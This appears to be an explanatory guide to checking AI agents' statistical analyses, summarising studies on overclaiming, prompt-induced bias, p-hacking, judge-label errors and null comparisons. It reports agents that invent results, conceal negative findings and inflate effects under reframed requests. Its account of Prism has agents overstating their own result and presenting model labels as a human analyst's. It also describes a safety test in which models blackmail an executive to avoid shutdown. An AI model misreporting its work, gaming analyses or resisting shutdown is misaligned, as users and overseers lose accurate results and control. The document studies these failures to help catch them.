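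In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the agent's conclusions were also weaker than its calculations. The agent, also called Kosmos, is a system from Edison Scientific that works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, analysing data and reading papers before it writes its reports. The developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They asked scientists to check each statement with their own analysis or in the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had relied on.

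The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, including 85.5% of those from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature, and only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. These percentages imply 55, 28 and 19 statements, respectively. With only 19 statements, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure extends about 22 points either way, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The scientists judged only accuracy, so trivial and tautological statements could be rated accurate.

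### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) examines how agents reach their conclusions, using more than 25,000 runs in eight areas of laboratory science, from molecular simulation to identifying the metals in an unknown solution. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all old by now.

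The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of the runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). It labelled each step, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and marked how the steps depended on one another. In 68% of these runs, the agent collected some evidence that it never used. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In 26%, it revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence.

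Experts who reviewed the annotations of 25 runs agreed with 95.7% of the labels. That supports the labelling, although it is easier to accept an existing label than to choose the same one independently. A bigger problem is that every reply from a tool counted as evidence, so a routine message that the agent had no reason to mention again could count as ignored. This may be why the rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mainly required following a procedure. The 60% rate in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses is more relevant to data analysis.

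The 26% is a share of all the annotated runs, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and there was nothing to revise. So it doesn't mean that agents reject contrary evidence three times out of four.

An "at least once" rate can be misleading when used to compare models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left evidence unused in 81% of its runs, GPT-4o in 77% and GPT-OSS-120B in only 35%. Yet Claude performed best on the tasks and revised its hypotheses most often, in 41% of runs compared with 21% and 13% for the other two. It also tended to make more tool calls, and an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some unused.

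### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The rates for Kosmos and AutoResearchEval are not directly comparable because one counts statements and the other counts runs. In Kosmos, 20.6% of statements were inaccurate, while agents in AutoResearchEval overclaimed in 78.1% of runs. The three Kosmos reports supplied an average of 34 checked statements each. If errors occurred independently at the 20.6% rate, more than 99.9% of reports with 34 statements would contain at least one inaccurate statement. Counted by report, Kosmos would therefore look worse than the agents in AutoResearchEval.

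The studies also use different standards of correctness. P-Bench compares a p-value with one reference analysis, while the scientists who checked Kosmos could accept a statement if their own analysis supported it. The AutoResearchEval judge could fault an accurate statement as an overclaim. The same run might therefore pass one check and fail another.

How often agents overclaim also depends on the task. An agent given a cleaned dataset and a specified outcome has little room for circular validation, while one given an open question and no suitable data may simulate the answer. Fei and colleagues decline to compare their own two kinds of task because the two differ in subject and in the type of contribution required. The wording of a request can also change an agent's conclusion, and each study used its own prompts.

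An average across the studies would therefore have no clear meaning, even if they had all tested the same models. The most useful figure for someone reading an agent's report is the one from the most similar task. The clinical study is the closest guide to a standard analysis of a clean dataset, and AutoResearchEval is the closest to an open-ended project.

### What improves with stronger models

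AutoResearchEval gives the best comparison between models, because all eight systems attempted the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall. The table shows its share for eight of the patterns, alongside the lowest and highest shares among the eight systems.

| Failure pattern | Claude Opus 4.8 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming and concealed negative results | 86% | 69% | 88% |
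| Conclusion the method does not support | 80% | 72% | 81% |
| Circular validation | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| Side effect of the pipeline reported as a finding | 50% | 45% | 64% |
| Flaw diagnosed but left uncorrected | 84% | 60% | 92% |
| Invented results | 3% | 3% | 36% |
| Invented methods or citations in the report | 14% | 14% | 66% |
| Coding faults and numerical instability | 8% | 8% | 44% |

Invention and coding faults were much rarer in the strongest systems, but overclaiming, unsupported conclusions and circular validation were common in every system. With 100 runs per system, gaps of up to about ten points may be due to chance, so most of the differences in the first four rows are weak evidence of which model is better.

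GPT-5 mini, one of the weaker systems, had the lowest rate of overclaiming. It also stopped prematurely in 44 runs, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8, and a run with fewer results has fewer to exaggerate. Similarly, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate of uncorrected flaws, but its self-reviews were superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8, so it may have found fewer flaws to correct.

Fei and colleagues conclude that stronger models are unlikely to eliminate unsupported claims. Agents could often catch these claims by comparing the report with the files from the same run, which they are already able to do but don't. In the laboratory study, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success, and the choice between two harnesses accounted for only 1.5%. But neither harness forced the agent to check its conclusions, so the result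 does not show that a stricter harness would fail.

Other evidence suggests that instructions and training can help. In the clinical study, the agent at first tested the assumptions of its statistical model in none of the runs, but it did so in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers explicitly asked for such tests. Fisher-R1 improved after training that rewarded correct statistics, even though its underlying models were small and old. Overclaiming may therefore have persisted across the eight systems partly because they all had a prompt that did not require corrections and no outside check on the method.

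All these studies predate the leading models of autumn 2026, so current rates could be lower. Fei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, refusing a report until the agent has either fixed the flaw it found or changed the claim. This change would not depend on a better model.

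## Asking for an analysis without inviting a desired answer

The first safeguard against a misleading finding is the wording of the request. In several experiments from 2026, requests that hinted at a desired answer changed the conclusions models drew from the same data, and sometimes their estimates.

### Estimates and verdicts

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) divides an analysis into two layers. The *design layer* consists of the choices about method that produce the estimates, such as what to measure, which cases to include and which statistical model to fit. The *verdict layer* is the rule that turns the estimates into a conclusion. For example, the rule might be that a hypothesis is supported if at least four of six effects are negative and statistically significant.

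The conclusion about variant C's nine-point drop in sycophancy can depend on the decision rule. Treating the replies of C and the baseline as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of about 0.5 to 17.5 points. Suppose that only drops of at least five points matter to the team. C reduced sycophancy under a rule that the interval must exclude zero and the estimate must be at least five points, but the result is inconclusive under a rule that the whole interval must lie above five points. Both rules are defensible, so an analyst who chooses between them after seeing the interval is also choosing the conclusion.

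Alizadeh and colleagues tested the two layers on data that 73 human teams had already used to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent ran the whole analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt and another 20 times with instructions to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

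| Agent and request | Runs that supported the hypothesis | Estimates significantly in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% |
| Claude Code, supportive results requested | 18 of 20 | 26.0% |
| Codex, neutral | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Codex, supportive results requested | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed while its estimates barely changed, and Codex's verdicts and estimates both stayed largely the same. With the neutral prompt, both agents were about as cautious as the human teams, of which 8 out of 72 had supported the hypothesis. In a third condition, the prompt assigned the agents the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This changed some of their methods, but supportive verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be due to chance.

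Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to plans that set no rule for reaching a verdict. Under the slanted prompt, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. But 18 of the 20 runs ended in support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have too. Under the neutral prompt, no run with a rule ended in support.

A rule therefore seems to offer little protection if the agent writes it after learning which answer the user wants. In one run, the agent replaced a test that its plan required with a looser one. In another, it counted a p-value of 0.10 as support. The agent also quoted rules from its plan less often under the slanted prompt, in two of the 20 conclusions compared with ten under the neutral prompt.

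### Whether a request can change the estimates too

These results come from one dataset, and other studies found that more than the verdict can change. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. One of the questions was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The instructions ranged from sceptical to neutral to two versions that told the agent to search for supportive results.

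Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the instructions that pushed hardest for support than under the sceptical ones. On two of the three datasets, the agents also reported smaller p-values when told to search for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, much like the assigned belief about immigration.

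A much milder hint was enough to shift models' estimates in another study. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) gave 14 models simulated hospital prices from before and after a merger, so the true effect was known. The neutral prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger", while two others asked the model to "show" that prices had risen or had not. The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt tended to shift the most. When asked to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates. Choosing a model for its accuracy on neutral questions may therefore not protect a team that asks leading ones.

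Most worryingly, AI agents can inflate effects in response to a request that sounds responsible. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested the two agents in 640 analyses of data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and both agents refused open requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented a search through many versions of the analysis as a legitimate way of reporting uncertainty, the agents did the search and reported inflated effects. The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices open.

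An agent's refusal of an openly improper request is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a more respectable one. Someone who asks for a range of analyses in good faith should settle on the main analysis first and ask for the whole range, including the least favourable results.

The studies seem to disagree on whether a request changes the estimates or only the verdict, but part of the disagreement may come from which estimates they counted. Alizadeh and colleagues pooled every estimate from each run, an average of 53 per run for Claude Code with the neutral prompt. Bertran and colleagues recorded only the main result that each run reported. If an agent computed the same 50 estimates under both prompts, but presented the most favourable one as its main result only under the slanted prompt, the reported estimate would change even though the pooled estimates stayed the same.

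Allen and Peterson also recorded one overall estimate per response and counted a conclusion of "no effect" as zero. Some of the apparent change in their estimates could therefore be a change in whether responses concluded there was an effect.

The amount of freedom in the analysis probably matters too, as Asher and colleagues found, but analyses of randomised experiments can also be affected. The 66-point gap in the study by Bertran and colleagues came from a randomised trial of AI coding tools, even though the agents knew in advance exactly which quantity to estimate.

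Researchers have tested neutral wording and hidden labels, two of the precautions below, fairly directly on models. The others come mainly from research on people, and there is at most indirect evidence that they work for AI agents. None of the studies tested the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Ask a neutral question

A neutral request asks whether two things differ, without saying which answer would be welcome. Balani and Panda tested how the wording of a request affects a language model's conclusions. They gave the model summaries of finished results with four kinds of request and collected 480 responses. A judge model, given the correct interpretation, checked each conclusion. With neutral requests, 0% to 3% of conclusions were wrong, depending on the data.

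Asking for harsh criticism was no safer than asking for good news. When the data contained a clear effect, asking the model to be "as brutally critical as possible" led it to a wrong conclusion in 97% of responses, usually because it treated the effect as suspect. When the study was too small to settle the question, asking the model to search for signs of significance led it to a wrong conclusion every time, mostly because it described the result as good evidence of no effect rather than as inconclusive.

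None of the requests changed the model's conclusion when another factor clearly explained the apparent effect. This suggests that wording matters most when the evidence is ambiguous.

Telling the model to be honest did not improve on neutral wording. For the small study, the model drew the wrong conclusion in 4 of 30 responses when told to be completely honest and in 1 of 30 when asked neutrally, a difference that could be due to chance. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK AI Security Institute, similarly found that rewriting a user's claim as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were barely sycophantic when users asked a question, but sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when users stated the same idea as a claim. The topics were hobbies, relationships and health, so the size of the effect may differ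 for data analysis.

The request should also state that "no difference" and "the data are inconclusive" are acceptable answers. In the number-series experiment, allowing "random" as an answer prevented most of the false patterns.

### Fix the outcome, the threshold and the rule

The team should next name one primary outcome, the measure on which the main conclusion will be based. Otherwise, an agent analysing the ten variants can choose its headline result from 60 comparisons. Naming the outcome still leaves many other choices to the agent. Bertran and colleagues told every agent which quantity to estimate, yet on one dataset the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The request should therefore also specify which cases to exclude and which statistical method to use, as far as the team can decide this in advance.

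The team also has to state the smallest effect that would matter for its decision. With this threshold, an analysis can rule out trivial effects and distinguish "there is no difference that matters" from "there are too few data to tell", which the model in Balani and Panda's experiment often failed to do. The idea comes from human research, and none of the studies above tested whether it improves an agent's conclusions.

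Once the team has set a threshold, the person requesting the analysis should write the verdict rule, because an agent that knows the desired answer may write one that favors it. The agent should then quote the rule in its conclusion and show the numbers it used. The evidence for this is indirect, since Alizadeh and colleagues studied only rules that the agents wrote themselves.

Human researchers often make such commitments through *preregistration*, publicly recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for doing the same in experiments on agents, because trying one more configuration is so easy that the search for a good result can become routine and "largely invisible".

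Preregistration protects less when the data already exist, because an analyst can see the result before writing the plan. The agents in the immigration study had access to the data while they wrote their plans. A team can reduce this problem by showing the agent only a description of the columns, saving its finished plan with a timestamp, and then giving the agent the data.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a stricter version for studies in which a model labels the data. The researcher fixes the prompt and settings, specifies which future models will qualify, and runs the final test on the first qualifying model released. Thomas and colleagues created two labelling tasks with no real effect and found configurations that made one appear. In about 73% of cases, the false effect did not carry over to the next model.

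Some of those false effects may have been chance results, which tend to disappear in a new test. In one task, a configuration counted as producing a false effect if at least 53% of about 100 labels favoured the desired answer, when the true share was 50%. A fair coin tossed 100 times would give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time.

The experiment is still relevant to the ten variants, because a judge model may well have labeled which of their replies were sycophantic. If the team rewrites the judge's prompt until variant C looks good, the verdict will be misleading even if the rule for reaching it is strict. The team should settle the judge's prompt before it compares any variants.

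### Hide which condition is which

Clinical researchers often hide from the analyst which patients received the treatment, so that the analyst's expectations don't bias the results. Hiding labels from a model serves a similar purpose, because a model may have expectations even when the request is neutral.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, had agents analyse the same numbers under different labels, in 1,800 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2. In a medical task, the agents had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer, and the exposure was labelled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X". The other tasks concerned election fraud and the chances of military success.

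In all three areas, agents said yes most often when the label matched their expectations, least often when it contradicted them, and at a rate in between when it was neutral. The estimates followed the same pattern. Some agents also changed their methods depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task.

A neutral label does not guarantee a more accurate answer. Yang had built a real harmful effect into the medical data, so the alcohol label pushed agents towards the correct answer. But a team running an experiment usually wants to know what its own data show, and hiding the labels helps keep the model's expectations from influencing the answer. More precise instructions about what to estimate and which variables came after the exposure reduced the label's influence but did not remove it.

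In the ten-variant experiment, the team could replace the models' names with random codes and remove descriptions of the training recipes. It should also check file names and comments, since an agent can read those. The definitions of the measures should stay visible, because the agent needs them to recognise a tautological finding such as the correlation between refusals and helpfulness.

### Ask for every comparison

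The request should require a list of every comparison the agent made, including those where it found nothing and those it abandoned, so readers can see how selective the summary is and correct for it.

This requirement also comes from human research. An agent may well comply, as the clinical study's agent usually did when researchers asked it to test its assumptions. But it can omit items from its list, so someone should check the list against the run record.

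### Two requests for the same experiment

Suppose the team designed variant C to be less sycophantic. A poor request might read:

> We trained variant C to be less sycophantic than our baseline. Here are the results for all ten variants. Show how well it worked and pull out the most interesting findings for our announcement.

This request reveals the desired answer and takes success for granted. "Most interesting" invites post hoc selection, and nothing in the request says what would count as failure. A better version might read:

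> The file contains replies from eleven models, M1 to M11, to the same 200 prompts. The scoring rules are attached. Does the sycophancy rate differ between M4 and M9?
>
> Estimate the difference with a 95% confidence interval, taking into account that both models answered the same prompts. Differences under five percentage points do not matter for our decision. Choose one verdict:
>
> - "M4 is lower" or "M9 is lower", if the whole interval lies more than five points from zero in that direction
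> - "No difference that matters", if the whole interval lies within five points of zero
> - "Inconclusive", otherwise
>
> Any of these answers is useful to us. Quote the rule in your conclusion and show the numbers you applied it to. Each model comes from a single training run, so do not draw conclusions about the training recipes.
>
> In an appendix, give all six rates for all eleven models, with confidence intervals. List every analysis you ran, including those that found nothing and those you dropped. Do not highlight any of these results in the summary.

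Only the team knows that M4 is variant C and M9 is the baseline, and it reveals this after the agent submits its verdict. The team can then calculate the remaining 59 comparisons from the appendix.

With the invented results, the verdict would probably be "inconclusive", because the interval of 0.5 to 17.5 points includes drops too small to matter. Matching the replies by prompt could narrow the interval, but to exclude those drops it would have to shrink from about ±8.5 points to less than ±4. With independent samples, that would take more than 900 prompts per model. If the team writes the rule before the experiment, it can see that 200 prompts are probably too few while it can still add more.

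## Checking that each claim says something and rests on the data

Even a carefully worded request can produce a summary with vacuous findings, so someone has to check the summary. It makes sense to start with what each claim means and where it comes from, because a tautological finding can pass any statistical test.

### Splitting a summary and tracing its numbers

A sentence often contains several claims that need different evidence. Finding (a), that variant C cuts sycophancy from 30% to 21%, contains at least five claims.

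| Claim | What should back it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline's rate was 30% | 60 sycophantic labels in 200 replies | A different count |
| Variant C's rate was 21% | 42 sycophantic labels in 200 replies | A different count |
| C would also be less sycophantic on new prompts | A confidence interval for the difference | An interval that includes zero |
| The training recipe caused the drop | Several training runs of each recipe | Equally large gaps between runs of one recipe |
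| The labels identify sycophancy | A comparison with human labels | Labelling errors that differ between the models |

The results table supports only the first two claims. The third barely holds, since the interval runs from 0.5 to 17.5 points and so starts just above zero. The fourth has no support because each variant was trained only once, so the summary should say that C's rate "was lower", not that C "cuts" sycophancy.

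To trace a number, the reader finds its cell in the results table, then the code that filled the cell, then the raw data that the code counted. The last step matters because a correct calculation can run on the wrong rows. For example, if the code silently dropped replies that timed out, the 21% might be 38 of 181 replies instead of 42 of 200.

Software can do much of this tracing. *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a platform that takes language models from a dataset to a finished paper and links the reported results to the code and data behind them. With older ChatGPT models and simple questions, data-to-paper reproduced published findings without major errors in about 80% to 90% of cases, but harder problems needed human help.

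### Findings that had to come out as they did

For each claim, the reader should try to describe a plausible result that would have made it false. If there is none, the claim is tautological.

This applies to findings of "no effect" too. *Prism* (Thomson, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that run experiments on safety tests. One agent planned to delete a sentence from a model's prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Another warned that if the search text differed from the prompt by even a hyphen, the code would delete nothing and give no error. Both groups would then get the same prompt, and the sentence would almost certainly appear to make no difference. The agent's remedy was to make the code confirm that the prompt had changed.

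Tautologies often arise because two metrics share a component. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, give the example of correlating nerve cells' activity after a treatment with the change in their activity from before the treatment. The later measurement, Y, is part of both quantities, so they can be correlated even if Y is unrelated to the earlier measurement, X. If X and Y are unrelated and both have standard deviation σ, the covariance of Y with the change, Y − X, is σ², and the standard deviation of the change is √2σ. The correlation is therefore σ²/(σ × √2σ), or about 0.71. The same problem arises when a team correlates models' final scores with their improvement since an earlier test.

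Selecting cases by their outcome and then reporting that outcome causes a similar problem. Suppose the team takes the 60 prompts on which the baseline was sycophantic and finds that variant C was not sycophantic on 42 of them. It could report that C fixes 70% of the baseline's failures. But if every prompt had a 30% chance of drawing a sycophantic reply from either model, the team should expect this result even if C were no better. Rerunning the baseline would also eliminate about 42 of the original failures, while producing about 42 new ones among the other 140 prompts. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the false improvement would usually be smaller.

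Testing a pattern on the data that suggested it is called circular analysis, or "double dipping". Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the problem in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using brain scans of people who looked at pictures while doing one of two tasks. The researchers first used all the data to select brain locations whose activity differed between conditions. They split the data in half only afterwards, then trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier appeared to identify both the task and the type of picture with over 90% accuracy.

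Random numbers gave equivalent results, although the true accuracy on them was 50%. Splitting the data did not prevent this because the selection had already used both halves. Once the researchers corrected this, accuracy on the random data fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so double dipping had created that finding. Accuracy for the type of picture fell to about 75%, so double dipping had inflated it.

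Kriegeskorte and colleagues looked at 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 57 had at least one analysis that used the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. They did not think that all 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion can be small or irrelevant to the main claim. But in one of their simulations, a test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them in 20 of 100 runs, even though the selection step used a strict statistical standard. An agent makes the same mistake if it notices that variant C does especially well on medical prompts and then tests this on the same prompts instead of new ones.

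Some validations cannot fail. If the team checks its sycophancy labels by rerunning the same judge model with the same instructions, high agreement shows only that the judge is consistent. This is a form of circular validation, which Fei and colleagues list among the failure patterns of research agents.

Suspiciously perfect results are worth checking. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research projects run by agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Models presented degenerate results as "successful hypothesis validation", including a prediction error of exactly zero and dummy reward signals. In another case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison meaningless. These are anecdotes about 2025 models, and the paper gives no failure rates.

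### Working through the refusal correlation

Finding (c) is that refusal rate and helpfulness score correlate at −0.9. Let r be the share of prompts a model refuses, and h the average helpfulness of the replies it does give. Because the scorer gives every refusal a zero, the helpfulness score is

H = (1 − r) × h.

Suppose h is 80 out of 100 for every model. A model that refuses 5% of prompts then scores 76, and one that refuses 20% scores 64. The correlation between r and H is exactly −1, although all the models answer equally well. Modest differences in h could easily weaken the correlation to −0.9.

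To find out whether there is anything more to the finding, the team should leave out the refusals and correlate r with h.

If the new correlation is near zero, the scoring rule probably explains the original one, and there is no evidence that more cautious models give worse answers. This would not rule out a relationship, because with only eleven models, chance alone can easily produce correlations between about −0.6 and +0.6.

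If the correlation is still strongly negative, models that refuse more also tend to give worse answers when they do reply. That would be a real finding, perhaps because training for caution made the answers vague. But the team should first check how the scorer treats partial refusals. If it counts them as answers and marks them down, the two measures still share a component. The team should also plot the eleven points, because two unusually cautious and unhelpful variants could produce the whole correlation. Makin and Orban de Xivry show that pooling two distinct groups can create a correlation that exists in neither.

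A positive correlation might mean that the more cautious models are better at answering, but it could also come from leaving refusals out of the scores. A model that refuses the hardest prompts is scored only on the easier ones, which raises its average. The same effect could hide a real negative relationship. The team can avoid this by comparing the models only on prompts that all eleven answered, though the conclusion would then apply only to such prompts.

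The combined score H is still useful. Someone choosing a model may well want refusals to count as zero, since a refusal doesn't help the user.

### Effects too small to matter

In finding (d), variant F's replies are 1.5 tokens longer than the baseline's. With 200,000 replies per model and a standard deviation of 150 tokens, the standard error of the difference is

150 × √(2/200,000) ≈ 0.47 tokens.

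The difference is about 3.2 standard errors from zero, which gives the reported p-value of about 0.002. With 2,000 replies per model, the same difference would be only 0.3 standard errors from zero, so it is significant because the sample is large.

Dividing the difference by the standard deviation instead gives a standardised effect of 0.01, which doesn't grow with sample size. If reply lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a random reply from F is longer than one from the baseline about 50.3% of the time.

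Whether 1.5 tokens matters depends on the *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest difference that would change a decision. Suppose the team decided in advance that it cares about changes of at least 20 tokens, or 5% of the average reply. An *equivalence test* uses two one-sided tests, one against +20 and one against −20, to check whether the data rule out both an increase and a decrease of that size. Here the estimate is about 39 standard errors below +20 and 45 above −20, so the data easily rule out both.

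You can get the same answer faster by checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −20 and +20 tokens. It runs from about 0.7 to 2.3, so the verdict is "no difference that matters", at least for these two models, even though the difference is statistically significant. The sample request in the previous section used a 95% interval, which is slightly stricter.

A different decision could need a different threshold. An extra 1.5 tokens makes replies about 0.4% longer, which might matter to a company that pays for a very large number of them. If the team had set the threshold at one token, the result would have been inconclusive, because the interval includes values above and below one.

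The equivalence test also prevents the opposite mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference. Suppose two models were each sycophantic on 30% of 200 prompts. The 90% interval for the difference would be about ±7.5 points, so the data could not rule out a difference of five points. Ruling that out would take about 455 prompts per model, even if the observed rates were identical.

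Models don't reliably make this kind of judgement themselves. At least one user has complained that Claude keeps trying to write papers about techniques that lower training loss by 0.001. The agent that reported a "9.8× improvement" between two object detectors that were both useless made a related mistake.

### Whether the metric measures what the claim names

The last row of the table for finding (a) concerns the word "sycophancy". If a judge model labelled the replies, the 30% and 21% are the shares of replies the judge called sycophantic.

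The judge's errors could account for the whole difference. Suppose each model gave 40 sycophantic replies out of 200, and the judge correctly flagged 36 of them in both cases. Among the other 160 replies, it wrongly flagged 24 from the baseline but only 6 from variant C. The judge would then have flagged 60 baseline replies and 42 from variant C, matching the reported 30% and 21% even though the models are equally sycophantic. This could happen if the judge misclassifies opening compliments as sycophancy and C's training removed them.

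The judge in this example labels 90.5% of the replies correctly, but labelling errors can bias later results even when accuracy exceeds 90% (*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, 2026). The bias depends on whether the errors differ between the groups being compared. Choosing a labelling model therefore means choosing a particular pattern of errors, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains.

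Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as identifying a politician's ideology or a writer's stance. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the human-label conclusion in significance or direction.

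GPT-4o, the best model, found a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%. Giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference, the overall error rate was 31%. The rate reached 50% for the smallest models, close to the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its size estimate was off by 40% on average.

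Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% (an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Errors were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05. Choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results would be even riskier, because 94% of the hypotheses with no difference had at least one combination that produced a false positive.

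These rates partly reflect the strict definition of an error. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence has hardly changed. The human labels are also only a sample, but Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for this uncertainty. The models they tested, which also included versions of Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma, are now old.

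Newer models can still make this kind of error. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowdworkers' labels for 1.25 million news comments. In Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, whereas in the human labels it fell by 0.12 points. Haiku tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Among non-toxic comments, it labeled 12% of those without a "you" toxic, and 51% of those with four or more. Deeper replies address other people more often, so Haiku labeled more of them toxic. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise.

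Overall agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 instead, it agreed with the crowd better than the open model Gemma did, but it still showed a false rise and Gemma did not. The team with the ten variants should therefore check the judge's errors separately for variant C and the baseline. These two have only 400 replies between them, so the team could also have people label every reply without knowing which model wrote it. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, although such small samples miss more real effects.

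A scoring rule can also define the behaviour too narrowly, as Thomson's agents found when they examined Agentic Misalignment, a safety test from Anthropic. The test measures how often a model resorts to blackmail after reading company emails that reveal an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The main score counts a reply only if the model emails the executive and uses the word "blackmail" or "leverage", and a grading model also judges the reply to be blackmail.

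In one experiment with GPT-4.1, this scorer counted all 72 replies that pressured the executive directly but none of the 39 that worked only through other people, such as by telling a sympathetic colleague to use the affair against him. In a later experiment, the agents removed three instructions from the prompt, including one that encouraged independent work. The blackmail score fell from 78% to 26%, but the share of replies that used the affair as leverage in any way fell only from 96% to 90%. The model had mostly switched to less direct methods, so anyone relying on the main score would have wrongly concluded that the new prompt prevented most of the blackmail.

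The agents then overstated their own result. Their report said the reductions in the model's willingness to use leverage "do not exist" because the six-point drop was not significant. With 50 replies per prompt, the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 4 points to a drop of about 16, so a meaningful reduction is possible.

One apparent effect also turned out to be a false alarm after the classifier was replaced. With the original classifier, which agreed only moderately with a second model (kappa 0.52), removing one instruction appeared to cut Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to shutdown from 88% to 55%. With a more reliable classifier (kappa 0.80) and new runs, the rates were 78% with the instruction and 75% without it.

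The agents supported their classifiers partly with a small check against labels from a "human analyst". But the analyst was one of the AI agents, and Thomson sent no messages between the opening prompt and the end of the investigation, so the "human" labels apparently came from a model.

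## Comparing the result with a case where nothing is there

An analysis can produce the same claim whether or not there is an effect, even if the count is correct and the metric is sensible. One way to check for this is a *null comparison*, running the same analysis where no effect can exist and looking at the results.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the reason as a ratio. The strength of a convincing result as evidence is

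Pr(convincing result, if the effect is real) / Pr(convincing result, if there is no effect).

Suppose an analysis gives a convincing result for 90% of real effects. If it also does so in 5% of cases with no effect, a convincing result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 18. If that false-positive rate is 45%, the odds only double. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI raises the false-positive rate because it produces convincing output with little effort, whether or not there is anything behind it. The null comparison therefore has to cover every step of the analysis, including picking the best result.

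### Shuffled labels

The most common null comparison is the *permutation test*. In finding (a), the judge labelled 60 of the baseline's 200 replies and 42 of variant C's as sycophantic. If the two models behave alike, it makes no difference which name is on which reply, so the team can shuffle the names:

1. Record the real difference, which is nine points.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' names.
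3. Recompute the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Count how often the shuffled difference is nine points or more in either direction. That share is the p-value.

If the team shuffled the names across all 400 replies, regardless of prompt, the share would be about 5%. This fits the earlier confidence interval, which only just excluded zero. Swapping within prompts usually gives a more sensitive test, because some prompts lead any model to flatter. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking whether two providers serve the same model, likewise shuffles the providers' names 1,000 times within each prompt template.

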